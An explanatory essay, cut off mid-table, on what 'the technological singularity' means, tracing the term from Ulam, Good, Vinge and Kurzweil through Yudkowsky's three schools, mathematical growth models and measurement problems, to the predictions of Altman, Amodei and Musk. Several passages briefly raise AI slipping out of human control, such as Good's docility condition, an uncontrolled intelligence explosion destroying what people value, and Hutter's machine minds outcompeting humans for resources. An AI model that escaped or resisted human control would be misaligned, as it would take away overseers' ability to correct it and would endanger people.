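# The technological singularity: what it means and whether its predicted outcomes stand or fall together

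## What do people mean by "the singularity"?

The technological singularity is a predicted turning point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so strange, that ordinary expectations about the future no longer hold. Most versions centre on machines more intelligent than people. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Since then writers have attached many other promises to it, from abundant energy to the end of ageing, and they have never agreed on what the turning point is.

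This causes practical trouble because people now argue about whether the event has already happened. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it had (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Elon Musk said much the same in November, under a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that a researcher at a rival company had just claimed to prove. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that he had only now learned of superintelligence's arrival, and that cars still could not drive themselves everywhere. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports both posts. Musk was looking at mathematics and LeCun at driving and robots, so each could be right about his own evidence. But people can disagree even when they share a test, as two South African experts did in van Rooyen's *SA experts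 split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026).

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task as well as a capable human. Some definitions require it to match only an ordinary adult, while others require it to match an expert in every profession. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

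Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. An intelligence explosion would occur if this process accelerated and soon produced superintelligence. Someone can expect recursive self-improvement without expecting an intelligence explosion. If each generation of systems were harder to design than the last, and the designers' added ability did not make up for the added difficulty, self-improvement could continue for a long time while slowing down.

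"Singularity" has at different times meant the intelligence explosion, the superintelligence that results from it, the speed of technological change in general, and the impossibility of predicting what comes after any of these. The four texts people usually cite for the term show how it came to have so many meanings.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the word into print in a memorial article for his friend John von Neumann. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalls a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. These trends, he writes, seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their present form. Ulam attributes this change to technology in general. His sentence doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann had helped found computing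 and had worked on the theory of automata.

The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity without using the word. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good defines it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Retellings often omit this condition, as organism.earth's *All quotes from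 Irving John Good's* does. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

In Good's account, a machine already far beyond human ability sets off the explosion. Later writing puts the events in a different order. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, start from human-level AI and ask whether an explosion would then produce vastly superhuman AI. A reader who treats the two as one argument lowers the trigger from "far better than any human" to "about as good as a human", which is a much larger claim about what ordinary ability can do.

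The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word and the mechanism together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that doing so would end the human era shortly after. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued for the consequences by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open up a similar gap between themselves and humans, and they might create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter timescale.

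Vinge called this a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt it first, because they made their living by extrapolating technology and more and more of them ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge thought, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In the scenario he sketched, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. Vinge, one of the main sources of the term, therefore thought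 that a good part of the material benefits could arrive without a singularity.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Technology helps to produce more technology, so progress is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each interval instead of adding a constant amount. He estimates that the rate of basic technical innovation doubles every decade and that the power of information technology doubles about every year. From the first figure he concludes that the twenty-first century will see on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice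 that rate, the second at four times, and so on, the ten decades add up to 20,460 years of progress.

In his account, people then merge with machines, adding machine intelligence to their own brains until the machine part does most of the thinking. He insists that the resulting civilisation is still human. He also expects many other changes, including control over ageing. Growth stays finite throughout, in his view, and looks like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced themselves.

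Kurzweil and Vinge would disagree about the date of the singularity even if they agreed on every fact. Vinge wrote that if machines can equal humans at all, people could surely build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. Kurzweil expects computers to pass the Turing test, which means conversing so well that a judge cannot tell them from a person, by the end of the 2020s, but he does not call that the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his reasoning, explains that he considers the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s not yet profound enough. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects the computing capacity produced each year to be a billion times more powerful than all of today's human intelligence. If a single machine matched humans in 2029, Vinge would expect the singularity almost at once, while Kurzweil would expect it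 about fifteen years later.

Kurzweil has also defined the singularity in more than one way. In the interview WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he says that the non-biological part of our intelligence will predominate, and that this is "basically what we mean by the singularity". BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* quotes him describing it as the point "where we no longer have control of AI", and as something we cannot imagine. In the 2005 chapter, however, he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the event horizon, and he described at book length what he expected there. Very fast change, mostly non-biological intelligence and the loss of control over AI could come decades apart, or one could come without the others.

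Kurzweil and Vinge both trace the idea of the singularity to a sentence by Ulam about a conversation with von Neumann. Kurzweil attributes the sentence to von Neumann and takes it to mean that human progress is exponential. Vinge thinks it comes close to his own idea but leaves out superhuman intelligence. The sentence supports less than either man would like. Ulam describes progress as "accelerating", which is true of many curves besides the exponential, and he gives the topic of the conversation without recording who said what.

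### Three schools

The clearest attempt to distinguish the term's meanings is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of advanced AI. It divides singularity thinking into three schools and gives each a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when new technologies, AI included, will arrive. |
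| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ in kind from anything so far. | Knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop and feeds back on itself. | The loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits. |

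He lists Kurzweil under accelerating change, Vinge under the event horizon, and Good and himself under the intelligence explosion.

The chain reaction in the last row requires each improvement in intelligence to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to nine more in total and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements. A small difference in the average therefore determines whether the process dies out or keeps growing, and the core claim doesn't establish whether the real average is above or below 1.

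The three core claims support each other. If change is speeding up, then technology that improves on human intelligence will arrive sooner than people expect. Once it arrives, minds that design better minds would speed up change further. A world that contains such minds would very likely be strange to us. A person can consistently hold all three claims, and many people do.

The strong claims conflict with one another. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to 2099. For illustration, if smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2029 and the forecaster assumes the same doubling rate afterward, transistor counts would double 35 times in the 70 years to 2099. The forecast would then be that a chip in 2099 has about 34 billion times as many transistors as one in 2029.

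Someone who holds the strong event-horizon claim has to reject that figure. For seventy years, minds that the forecaster cannot outguess would make the decisions about chips, and they may have no use for transistors. The strong intelligence-explosion claim also rules it out, because the two-year doubling reflects the speed at which human engineers think and build, and the new engineers would not be human. Kurzweil himself puts electronic circuits at several million times the speed of neurons. If the designers were a million times faster and manufacturing kept pace (Yudkowsky assumes nanotechnology here), two years would shrink to about a minute, and all thirty-five doublings would take less than forty minutes. That number is not a serious forecast, but any substantial speed-up would make the forecaster's extrapolation wrong.

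The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict in their strong forms. The strong version of the intelligence explosion is a prediction that superhuman minds will keep using their intelligence to become more intelligent until they reach physical limits. If their behaviour is absolutely unpredictable, as the strong version of the event horizon holds, nobody can justify that prediction.

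Kurzweil has a reply to the first of these conflicts. He argues that machines that improve their own design allow the old curve to continue once change has become too fast for unaided humans to follow, so the explosion happens on trend. But the figures in his chapter are hard to reconcile. He imagines scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's, who would make a century of progress in an hour, almost a million times the present rate. A rate that doubles every decade would reach that level around 2200, but he expects artificial intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by 2100. He can resolve this by letting the doubling time shrink as machines take over, and he does say that the growth rate of information technology itself grows. In that case, he can no longer use the doubling time he measured in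 2005 to date the events of 2099, and he has conceded most of what the intelligence-explosion school wanted.

The strong event-horizon claim looks like the weakest of the three. Its supporters usually argue from chess. To know where Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. That is true, but anyone who knew how good it was could predict that it would beat an amateur. One contributor to an early online debate, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, argues that animals living around people get by with simple models of human behaviour, which capture what matters to them. We might likewise draw some simple conclusions about minds far beyond ours.

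Vinge makes guesses about the world after the singularity, so he does not treat it as absolutely unpredictable, though that claim is attributed to him. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. (He suggests that a dog's mind running at high speed would not reach human insight in a thousand years.) He writes that our best guesses about the world after the singularity come from thinking about the strong kind. For example, such minds will communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, and they may copy and merge parts of themselves. He also calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, which is a claim from Yudkowsky's third school, so the schools are more useful for sorting claims than for sorting people.

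### Versions that do not need AI

Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. In the last two cases, the superhuman mind is an altered human mind.

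Vinge called the non-AI approach intelligence amplification and thought it very likely easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He suggested that the Internet, taken as a combination of people and machines, might bring about the singularity before anything else on his list. Yudkowsky's statement of the intelligence explosion also allows for this approach, with people using minds improved by brain–computer interfaces to design the next generation of interfaces. Kurzweil treats the merging of humans and machines as the central part of the singularity.

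So whether AI will reach human level and whether there will be a singularity are different questions on most of these definitions, although people use them interchangeably. Vinge himself conflates them when he grants that we might never see a singularity if the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle are right in their arguments against thinking machines. Those arguments do not rule out biologists improving human brains, which is also on Vinge's list. Good's argument is more vulnerable to them because it is about machines from the first line.

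### Why some researchers stopped using the word

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that writers mix the three schools into "Singularity paste". He also complained about a fourth meaning, which he called "Apocalyptism". He said that people who read secondhand accounts of the singularity conclude that some nerds expect an enormous, unspecified event, and dismiss it as "geek religion". He found other definitions empty. The Extropians, an early transhumanist group, once defined the singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow down, and he objected that nothing seems to follow from that. The software engineer Grady Booch argues that the word is too imprecise, and carries too much emotional baggage, for a rational discussion.

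Researchers who worried about advanced AI had an obvious substitute for "the singularity" in Good's older term, "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The change of vocabulary did not remove the ambiguity. The same paper says that later authors have called Good's idea "the Singularity", and it cites Vinge and Kurzweil together as examples. Yet Kurzweil's book defines the event by the pace of change and treats self-improving machines as one part of a much longer trend.

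Muehlhauser and Salamon make the narrower term more useful by considering three claims separately. The first is that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if human-level AI is built, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will then produce vastly superhuman AI. The third is that such an explosion could destroy everything we value if uncontrolled, but could benefit humanity enormously if controlled. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second, or accept both and find the third too gloomy or too hopeful. None of the three involves Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines or von Neumann's general acceleration of technology.

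## Can the singularity be defined precisely enough to test?

Muehlhauser and Salamon narrowed their three claims further by listing what they would not assume, including the continuation of Moore's law and any speed-up in AI progress. This makes the claims clearer, but testing them also requires a way to check whether they came true. Other writers have tried to make the singularity checkable, some in words and some in equations, but both groups lack an agreed way to measure intelligence.

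### Looking for a common core

After almost a decade of staging debates between supporters and critics, Eden (2016) concludes in *The Singularity Controversy* that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means that some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output, grows at a rising pace. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, which could take a few hours or several decades. Superintelligence can belong to machines or to enhanced humans, and Eden thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing the two scenarios.

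The features are hard to use as a test. Eden describes superintelligence as the level at which IQ scores and similar measures stop meaning anything, so by his description nobody could use a score to confirm that it had arrived. Discontinuity is a matter of judgement. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because he sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank this step above the earlier appearance of other complex systems. A believer in the singularity could agree with Chaisson about every event of the next fifty years but not about whether a singularity had taken place.

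The earlier *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes the singularity even more loosely, as an event or phase that radically changes human civilisation, a definition that also covers the invention of farming.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of "singularity" that he came across in the literature, without trying to find a common core. We can infer from his descriptions whether each meaning requires superhuman minds.

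| Meaning | What happens | Requires superhuman minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology. | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop. | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a mind smarter than any human. | Yes |
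| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict. | Not always |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, for example when machines succeed humanity. | Not always |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes. | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down. | No |
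| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date. | No |

Sandberg warns that writers often conflate things that would probably, but not necessarily, happen in parallel. Only two of his nine meanings strictly require superhuman minds, so Eden has to leave out many accounts to find superintelligence in every careful one. Some of the meanings contradict each other. In an intelligence explosion, progress speeds up from the singularity onwards, while at an inflexion point it begins to slow down. Sandberg mentions D. J. LePoire, who fitted the progress of physics to an S-shaped curve with its midpoint in 1925, so physics may already have had a singularity in the inflexion-point sense.

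Sandberg also describes a "linear takeover", in which superintelligence arrives without any acceleration. Suppose that people stay at 100 on some scale of ability, while machines start at 10 and gain 5 points a year. The machines reach 100 after 18 years, and their progress never speeds up. Onlookers might still report a sudden leap, because people notice differences between abilities close to their own more easily than differences far below. If the singularity is defined to require both superintelligence and acceleration, then predicting it means predicting how machines will overtake us as well as that they will.

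### Which quantity, how fast, and up to what point

Thorstad wants to refute the singularity hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, so he needs to define it precisely. He asks which quantity is supposed to grow, how fast it grows, and what break in history the growth leads to. The quantity he uses is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents.

The speed of growth depends on whether it is measured as a percentage change (relative growth) or as a difference (absolute growth). A rise from 2 to 4 is the same relative growth as a rise from 1 to 2, but twice the absolute growth. Exponential growth speeds up only in the absolute sense, because its percentage rate is constant. Thorstad shows that it can be slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with twenty years if it doubled every two. Most authors therefore assume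 hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad collects what advocates expect of the break in history. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel expect at least 100 to 1,000 times the human level of general intelligence. David Chalmers considers a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

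Intelligence still has no unit, so nobody can say what it would mean for a machine to be exactly 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. Thorstad asks for an explanation of the claim that AI has become thirty-three million times more intelligent in fifty years. He mentions one candidate measure, by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills and tests it on a set of puzzles. But a percentage score on puzzles stops at 100%, so it could not measure a thousandfold gain.

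There is a philosophical case for giving up on a precise definition. Every definition seems to rely on a term that is just as unclear, such as "intelligence explosion", "general intelligence" or "superhumanity". In its mathematical sense, the word refers to a point where equations break down, which nature probably never reaches. If it is a metaphor for rapid growth, a curve that later levels off fits the records people cite equally well.

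The complaint about unclear terms is justified for Eden's three features. It is a weaker objection to Thorstad's version, which mainly lacks a unit. An unclear concept can become useful once people agree on a way to measure it, as they did with temperature. Assessing the complaints about infinity and the records requires some algebra.

### When growth reaches infinity

Exponential growth never reaches infinity. If a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size, so that dx/dt = k·x, then after t years it has multiplied by exp(k·t). That number may be enormous, but it is always finite. To reach infinity at a definite date, x has to grow slightly more than in proportion to its size:

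dx/dt = k·x^(1+e), with e above 0.

Here k sets the pace and e is the strength of the extra feedback. The percentage growth rate is now k·x^e, which rises as x rises. To find the date of infinity, collect the x terms on one side and integrate from the starting value x0. This gives

1/x0^e − 1/x^e = e·k·t.

As x becomes infinite, 1/x^e shrinks to zero, which leaves

t* = 1/(e·k·x0^e).

The waiting time depends only on e and the initial growth rate, k·x0^e. Take x0 = 1 and k = 0.07, so that x initially grows 7% a year. Then x becomes infinite after about 14 years if e = 1, and after about 143 years if e = 0.1. Plain exponential growth at 7% multiplies x by only about 2.7 in 14 years.

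With e = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes about seven years, so infinitely many doublings fit within 14.3 years. Yudkowsky made the same argument about computers in 1996, in a passage that Hutter (2012) quotes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and computers begin to do the research, they will be twice as fast after two years. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so all the doublings fit into four years.

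The table adds a fourth curve, which also starts at about 7% a year but levels off at 100.

| Years | Levels off at 100 | Exponential | e = 0.1 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| 14 | 2.62 | 2.66 | 2.81 | 50 |
| 100 | 92 | about 1,100 | about 170,000 | infinite since year 14 |
| 140 | 99 | about 18,000 | about 10^17 | infinite since year 14 |

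After fourteen years, the curve that levels off, the exponential and the curve with e = 0.1 are within about 7% of each other, so any noisy record would fit all three. Yet x stops at a ceiling on the first, grows forever on the second and becomes infinite in year 143 on the third. The complaint about the records is therefore right when the feedback is weak, but strong feedback would be detectable much sooner.

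A real quantity must leave such a curve before t*, because the curve passes every finite level before that date and real quantities have limits. Sandberg cites a physical limit on how much information an object can hold, which is about 10^43 bits for a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre. Even if its capacity grew only exponentially, doubling every two years, a one-kilogram disk that holds a terabyte today would reach that limit in about 200 years.

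If x has a ceiling, whether t* is still a useful date depends on e. Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting level. With e = 1, x reaches it about seven and a half minutes before t*, so the ceiling hardly affects the forecast, but with e = 0.1, x reaches it about 36 years before t*.

Growth can fall below a hyperbolic curve long before it nears any physical limit. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model of world population that reaches infinity in 2026. Thorstad puts the actual population at 1.6 billion in 1900 and 4 billion in 1975. A simple hyperbola that passes through the 1900 figure and reaches infinity in 2026 gives 3.95 billion for 1975, very close to the actual figure, but about 200 billion for 2025. The actual population in 2025 was a little over 8 billion, because growth began to fall below the curve around 1970.

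Sandberg thinks a model that fails in this way can still be useful. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain points where quantities become infinite, and those points mark where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model would likewise be a warning that growth will stop following the model before the date of the infinity. Population growth did depart from its curve before 2026, by slowing down. But this kind of warning predicts little, because a take-off would also have counted as the predicted change, and a prediction that allows either can hardly be wrong.

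### Two kinds of growth explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes two types of growth explosion, both faster than ordinary exponential growth. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

They get a Type I explosion from a model in which machines do all the work of producing goods, so output no longer depends on the number of workers. Part of the output is used to build more machines, and each new machine adds more to output as technology improves. If this reinvestment initially contributes 5 percentage points of growth a year and technology improves by 2% a year, the contribution doubles every 35 years and reaches 40 points after about a century. A Type I explosion can therefore take a long time, and the model contains no date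 at which it happens.

A Type II explosion follows if machines also do all the work of finding new ideas, and each discovery makes further discoveries easier. The equation is then essentially the hyperbolic one above. Aghion, Jones and Jones also derive a Type II explosion from partial automation, without an intelligence explosion to set it off. (A note by Charles Jones on his copy of the chapter says that one step in that proof is wrong and that Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.)

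In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek put both types of explosion at the far end of a range of possible effects. At the other end, AI might slow growth. A permanent increase in the growth rate lies in between, like the Industrial Revolution, which took world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. Another such increase could transform the world without being an explosion of either type.

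Aghion, Jones and Jones say Vinge appears to predict a Type II explosion and Kurzweil a Type I. Kurzweil does insist that growth stays finite, but their reading of Vinge is more doubtful because his essay contains no equations. Sandberg points out that Vinge's idea of ever smarter minds on ever shorter timescales could lead to either type, depending on the exact formula. A small change in the formula can determine which type results. If the growth rate of x rises with the logarithm of x, x never reaches infinity, but if it rises with the square of the logarithm, x does so in finite time. Nobody has measured the feedback in AI research nearly accurately enough to distinguish such cases.

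### The scale on which intelligence is measured

These formulas assume that x has a unit. Economic output has one, because statisticians can add up what people buy and sell, but it is harder to find one for intelligence. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, takes the singularity to be the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially. (Aghion, Jones and Jones would not call exponential growth in output an explosion of either type.) Walsh then objects that whether growth is exponential depends entirely on the scale. If one measures intelligence by its logarithm, the same growth is a straight line. He gets round this by supposing that an appropriate and reasonable scale exists.

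In chess, whether a program's improvement is linear or exponential depends on how it is measured. On the Elo rating scale, a player with a 400-point lead has odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 40 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 26% a year.

Hutter gives a more extreme example, in which perfect chess has a strength of 1 and a program's strength rises steadily from 0, approaching 1 at the end of a year. There is no explosion on this scale, but replacing each strength I with 1/(1 − I) makes the program's strength approach infinity at the end of the year, while the ranking of players stays the same. Hutter prefers the original scale because a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5. But he admits that among nearly perfect minds a slight advantage might be decisive, as a split second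 can be in a race.

Rescaling of this kind changes the shape of the curve but not the ranking. If a program overtakes the world champion in March, it does so in March on every scale that ranks players the same way. A prediction that machines will pass a given human level therefore doesn't depend on the scale, but a prediction of exponential or infinite growth in intelligence does, so it needs a defense of the scale it uses. Thresholds and quantities with a natural unit, such as energy, are safer to use in tests than growth curves for intelligence.

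### Would anyone notice?

Even with an agreed scale, Hutter doubts that anyone would be in a position to do the measuring. He imagines a society of software minds inside a computer that keeps getting faster, speeding up the minds and their simulated surroundings equally. The inhabitants would notice no change within the simulation, because their thoughts and clocks would speed up together. If they could observe the real world, they would see it slow down.

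People outside would see the opposite. For a while they could record the software minds' activity and replay it slowly, but eventually their equipment would fall too far behind. Hutter adds that a society with good reasons to compress its data might look like noise from outside, since perfectly compressed data are indistinguishable from random data. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one.

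One answer is to distinguish a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a mind and its surroundings speed up together, its decisions are no better than before. If only the mind speeds up, it has longer to think about each thing it sees, so it should make better decisions, up to some limit. If the extra computing power is used to add more minds, no individual becomes smarter, although the society as a whole might.

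The puzzle is most serious for a computer that works on a fixed amount of matter. Hutter also considers minds that turn more and more of the world's matter into computers. He expects humans to end up competing with them for resources and probably losing, which people could notice without measuring the minds' intelligence. A test based on such effects in the outside world would avoid the puzzle, but it would not establish how intelligent the minds were.

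### Weak and strong singularities

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, tries to avoid having to choose a threshold. He defines a weak singularity as the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because, he argues, if a strong singularity happens, every other kind has happened too.

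In his basic model, human engineers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. He uses processor performance as a stand-in for intelligence and assumes it doubles every 18 months. When AI becomes as intelligent as its engineers, it takes over their work, and growth becomes hyperbolic with e = 1. If humans start out a hundred times as intelligent as the AI, it catches up in about ten years, and its modeled intelligence becomes infinite about two years later.

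Kendiukhov's argument for the strong definition holds for a single quantity. If machine intelligence passes every finite level, it passes whatever level someone has chosen to mark a singularity, but other quantities need not pass a threshold. Kendiukhov expects an enormous effect on technology and the economy, but Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which infinite intelligence may have only a modest direct effect on output, because production also needs physical tasks. Their model gives infinite output only if the superintelligence can speed up innovation in those tasks without limit. The argument also fails for the inflexion point on Sandberg's list, because a curve that accelerates all the way to infinity never slows down. Hutter's chess program approaches infinity on one scale without any leap in how well it plays.

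A more basic problem is that infinite intelligence is physically impossible, as Kendiukhov grants, so a strong singularity never happens and has no consequences. Growth has to stop at some finite level, and people would then have to decide whether that level was high enough to count as a singularity, which is the question he wanted to avoid.

The weak singularity does have a threshold, but its date depends on how one measures human intelligence. Kendiukhov cites estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, and puts the best computers of the time at 10^17. Computers had therefore already passed the lowest estimate, but would need about another forty years to reach the highest if their power doubled every 18 months. He offers his figures only to illustrate the model, and says that human intelligence relative to AI is extremely hard to measure.

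### What a testable definition needs

A testable prediction of the singularity must specify what quantity to measure, what level it has to reach, by what date, and who will decide whether it has. Most published versions leave out at least one of these. Vinge gave a range of dates and a threshold, superhuman intelligence, but no way to tell whether a machine had crossed it. Kurzweil comes closer. His forecast for the mid-2040s names a quantity, computing capacity, and the multiple of human intelligence it has to reach. But testing the forecast requires converting human intelligence into computing capacity, and the estimates Kendiukhov cites for a single brain differ by a factor of more than 100 billion.

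A precise date does not make a prediction testable if the event is vague. Sandberg mentions Gerald Hawkins's formula for the years in which humanity takes a "mindstep", a fundamental change in how people think. The dates get closer together as they approach 2053. Hawkins based the formula on five data points, and two historians could easily disagree about whether a mindstep occurred last year.

People can also draw conflicting conclusions from the same data. Theodore Modis collected turning points in evolution and history, and concluded that complexity grows along an S-shaped curve and is now near the midpoint. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of these turning points doubles every decade.

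Individual predictions about the singularity can be made precise enough to test. For example, someone could predict that the World Bank will report growth in world output of at least 30% for some year before 2050. Another prediction could be that, by the end of 2035, an AI system will design a successor without human help, and that the successor will beat it on tests an independent panel chose in advance. People could check either prediction without first agreeing on what intelligence is. But neither tests the singularity as a whole, because either outcome could happen without the other.

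## Which other predictions are bundled with it, and why?

Most writers who predict that machines will outthink people also predict what will follow, and these further predictions usually make the singularity sound wonderful or terrible. The predictions vary greatly between writers.

### What the authors promise and fear

Vinge wrote more about what would happen to minds than about living standards. In the best future he could imagine, humans would become their own successors, and the new minds would be kind to anyone who stayed unaltered. People could live for as long as they could make the universe last. In a bad future, the human race might die out, but he thought other outcomes were scarier, such as a world that kept human-like minds as components for routine tasks. He expected automation to cause true technological unemployment on the way to the singularity, and he did not promise cheap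 energy or new physics.

Kurzweil's list is longer and more optimistic. In his short summary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that intelligent robots on the scale of molecules will work throughout our bodies, brains and surroundings. They will overcome pollution and poverty, vastly extend life and provide virtual reality for all the senses. In the book's first chapter, he says we will be able to live as long as we want, which he distinguishes from living forever. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about him, the last step he foresees is that the merged civilisation of humans and machines will change the structure of the universe.

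In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Morris (2024) notes in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* that this could cover a wide range, since 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is almost fourteen. Altman expected "massive prosperity", and he expected that fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering "all of physics" would eventually become commonplace.

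A year later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he narrowed his prediction about physics. He wrote that researchers might solve high-energy physics, the study of elementary particles, in one year and begin colonising space the next. He also added fast connections between brains and computers to his predictions. Neither essay promises an end to ageing or mentions human extinction.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Millions of copies would run at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei predicts cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. He hopes for economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries, but calls that a dream scenario. He leaves out space travel because he thinks a science-fiction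 tone makes people take the subject less seriously.

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis predicts an abundance that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *Abundance* (2012), he and Steven Kotler argue that several fast-improving technologies, including AI, could meet everyone's basic needs within a generation. Elon Musk expects AI and robots to make goods so plentiful that work becomes optional. But at Diamandis's Abundance Summit in 2024, Musk also put the chance that AI ends humanity at around 10 or 20%.

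The table compares the authors with the most detailed lists of predictions. A dash means the text contains no such prediction. Kurzweil's column is based on the short statements that introduce his books, though the books themselves range more widely.

| Component | Vinge (1993) | Kurzweil (2005, 2024) | Altman (2024) | Altman (2025) | Amodei (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of ageing | Immortality, at best | People live as long as they want | — | — | Lifespan doubled to 150 |
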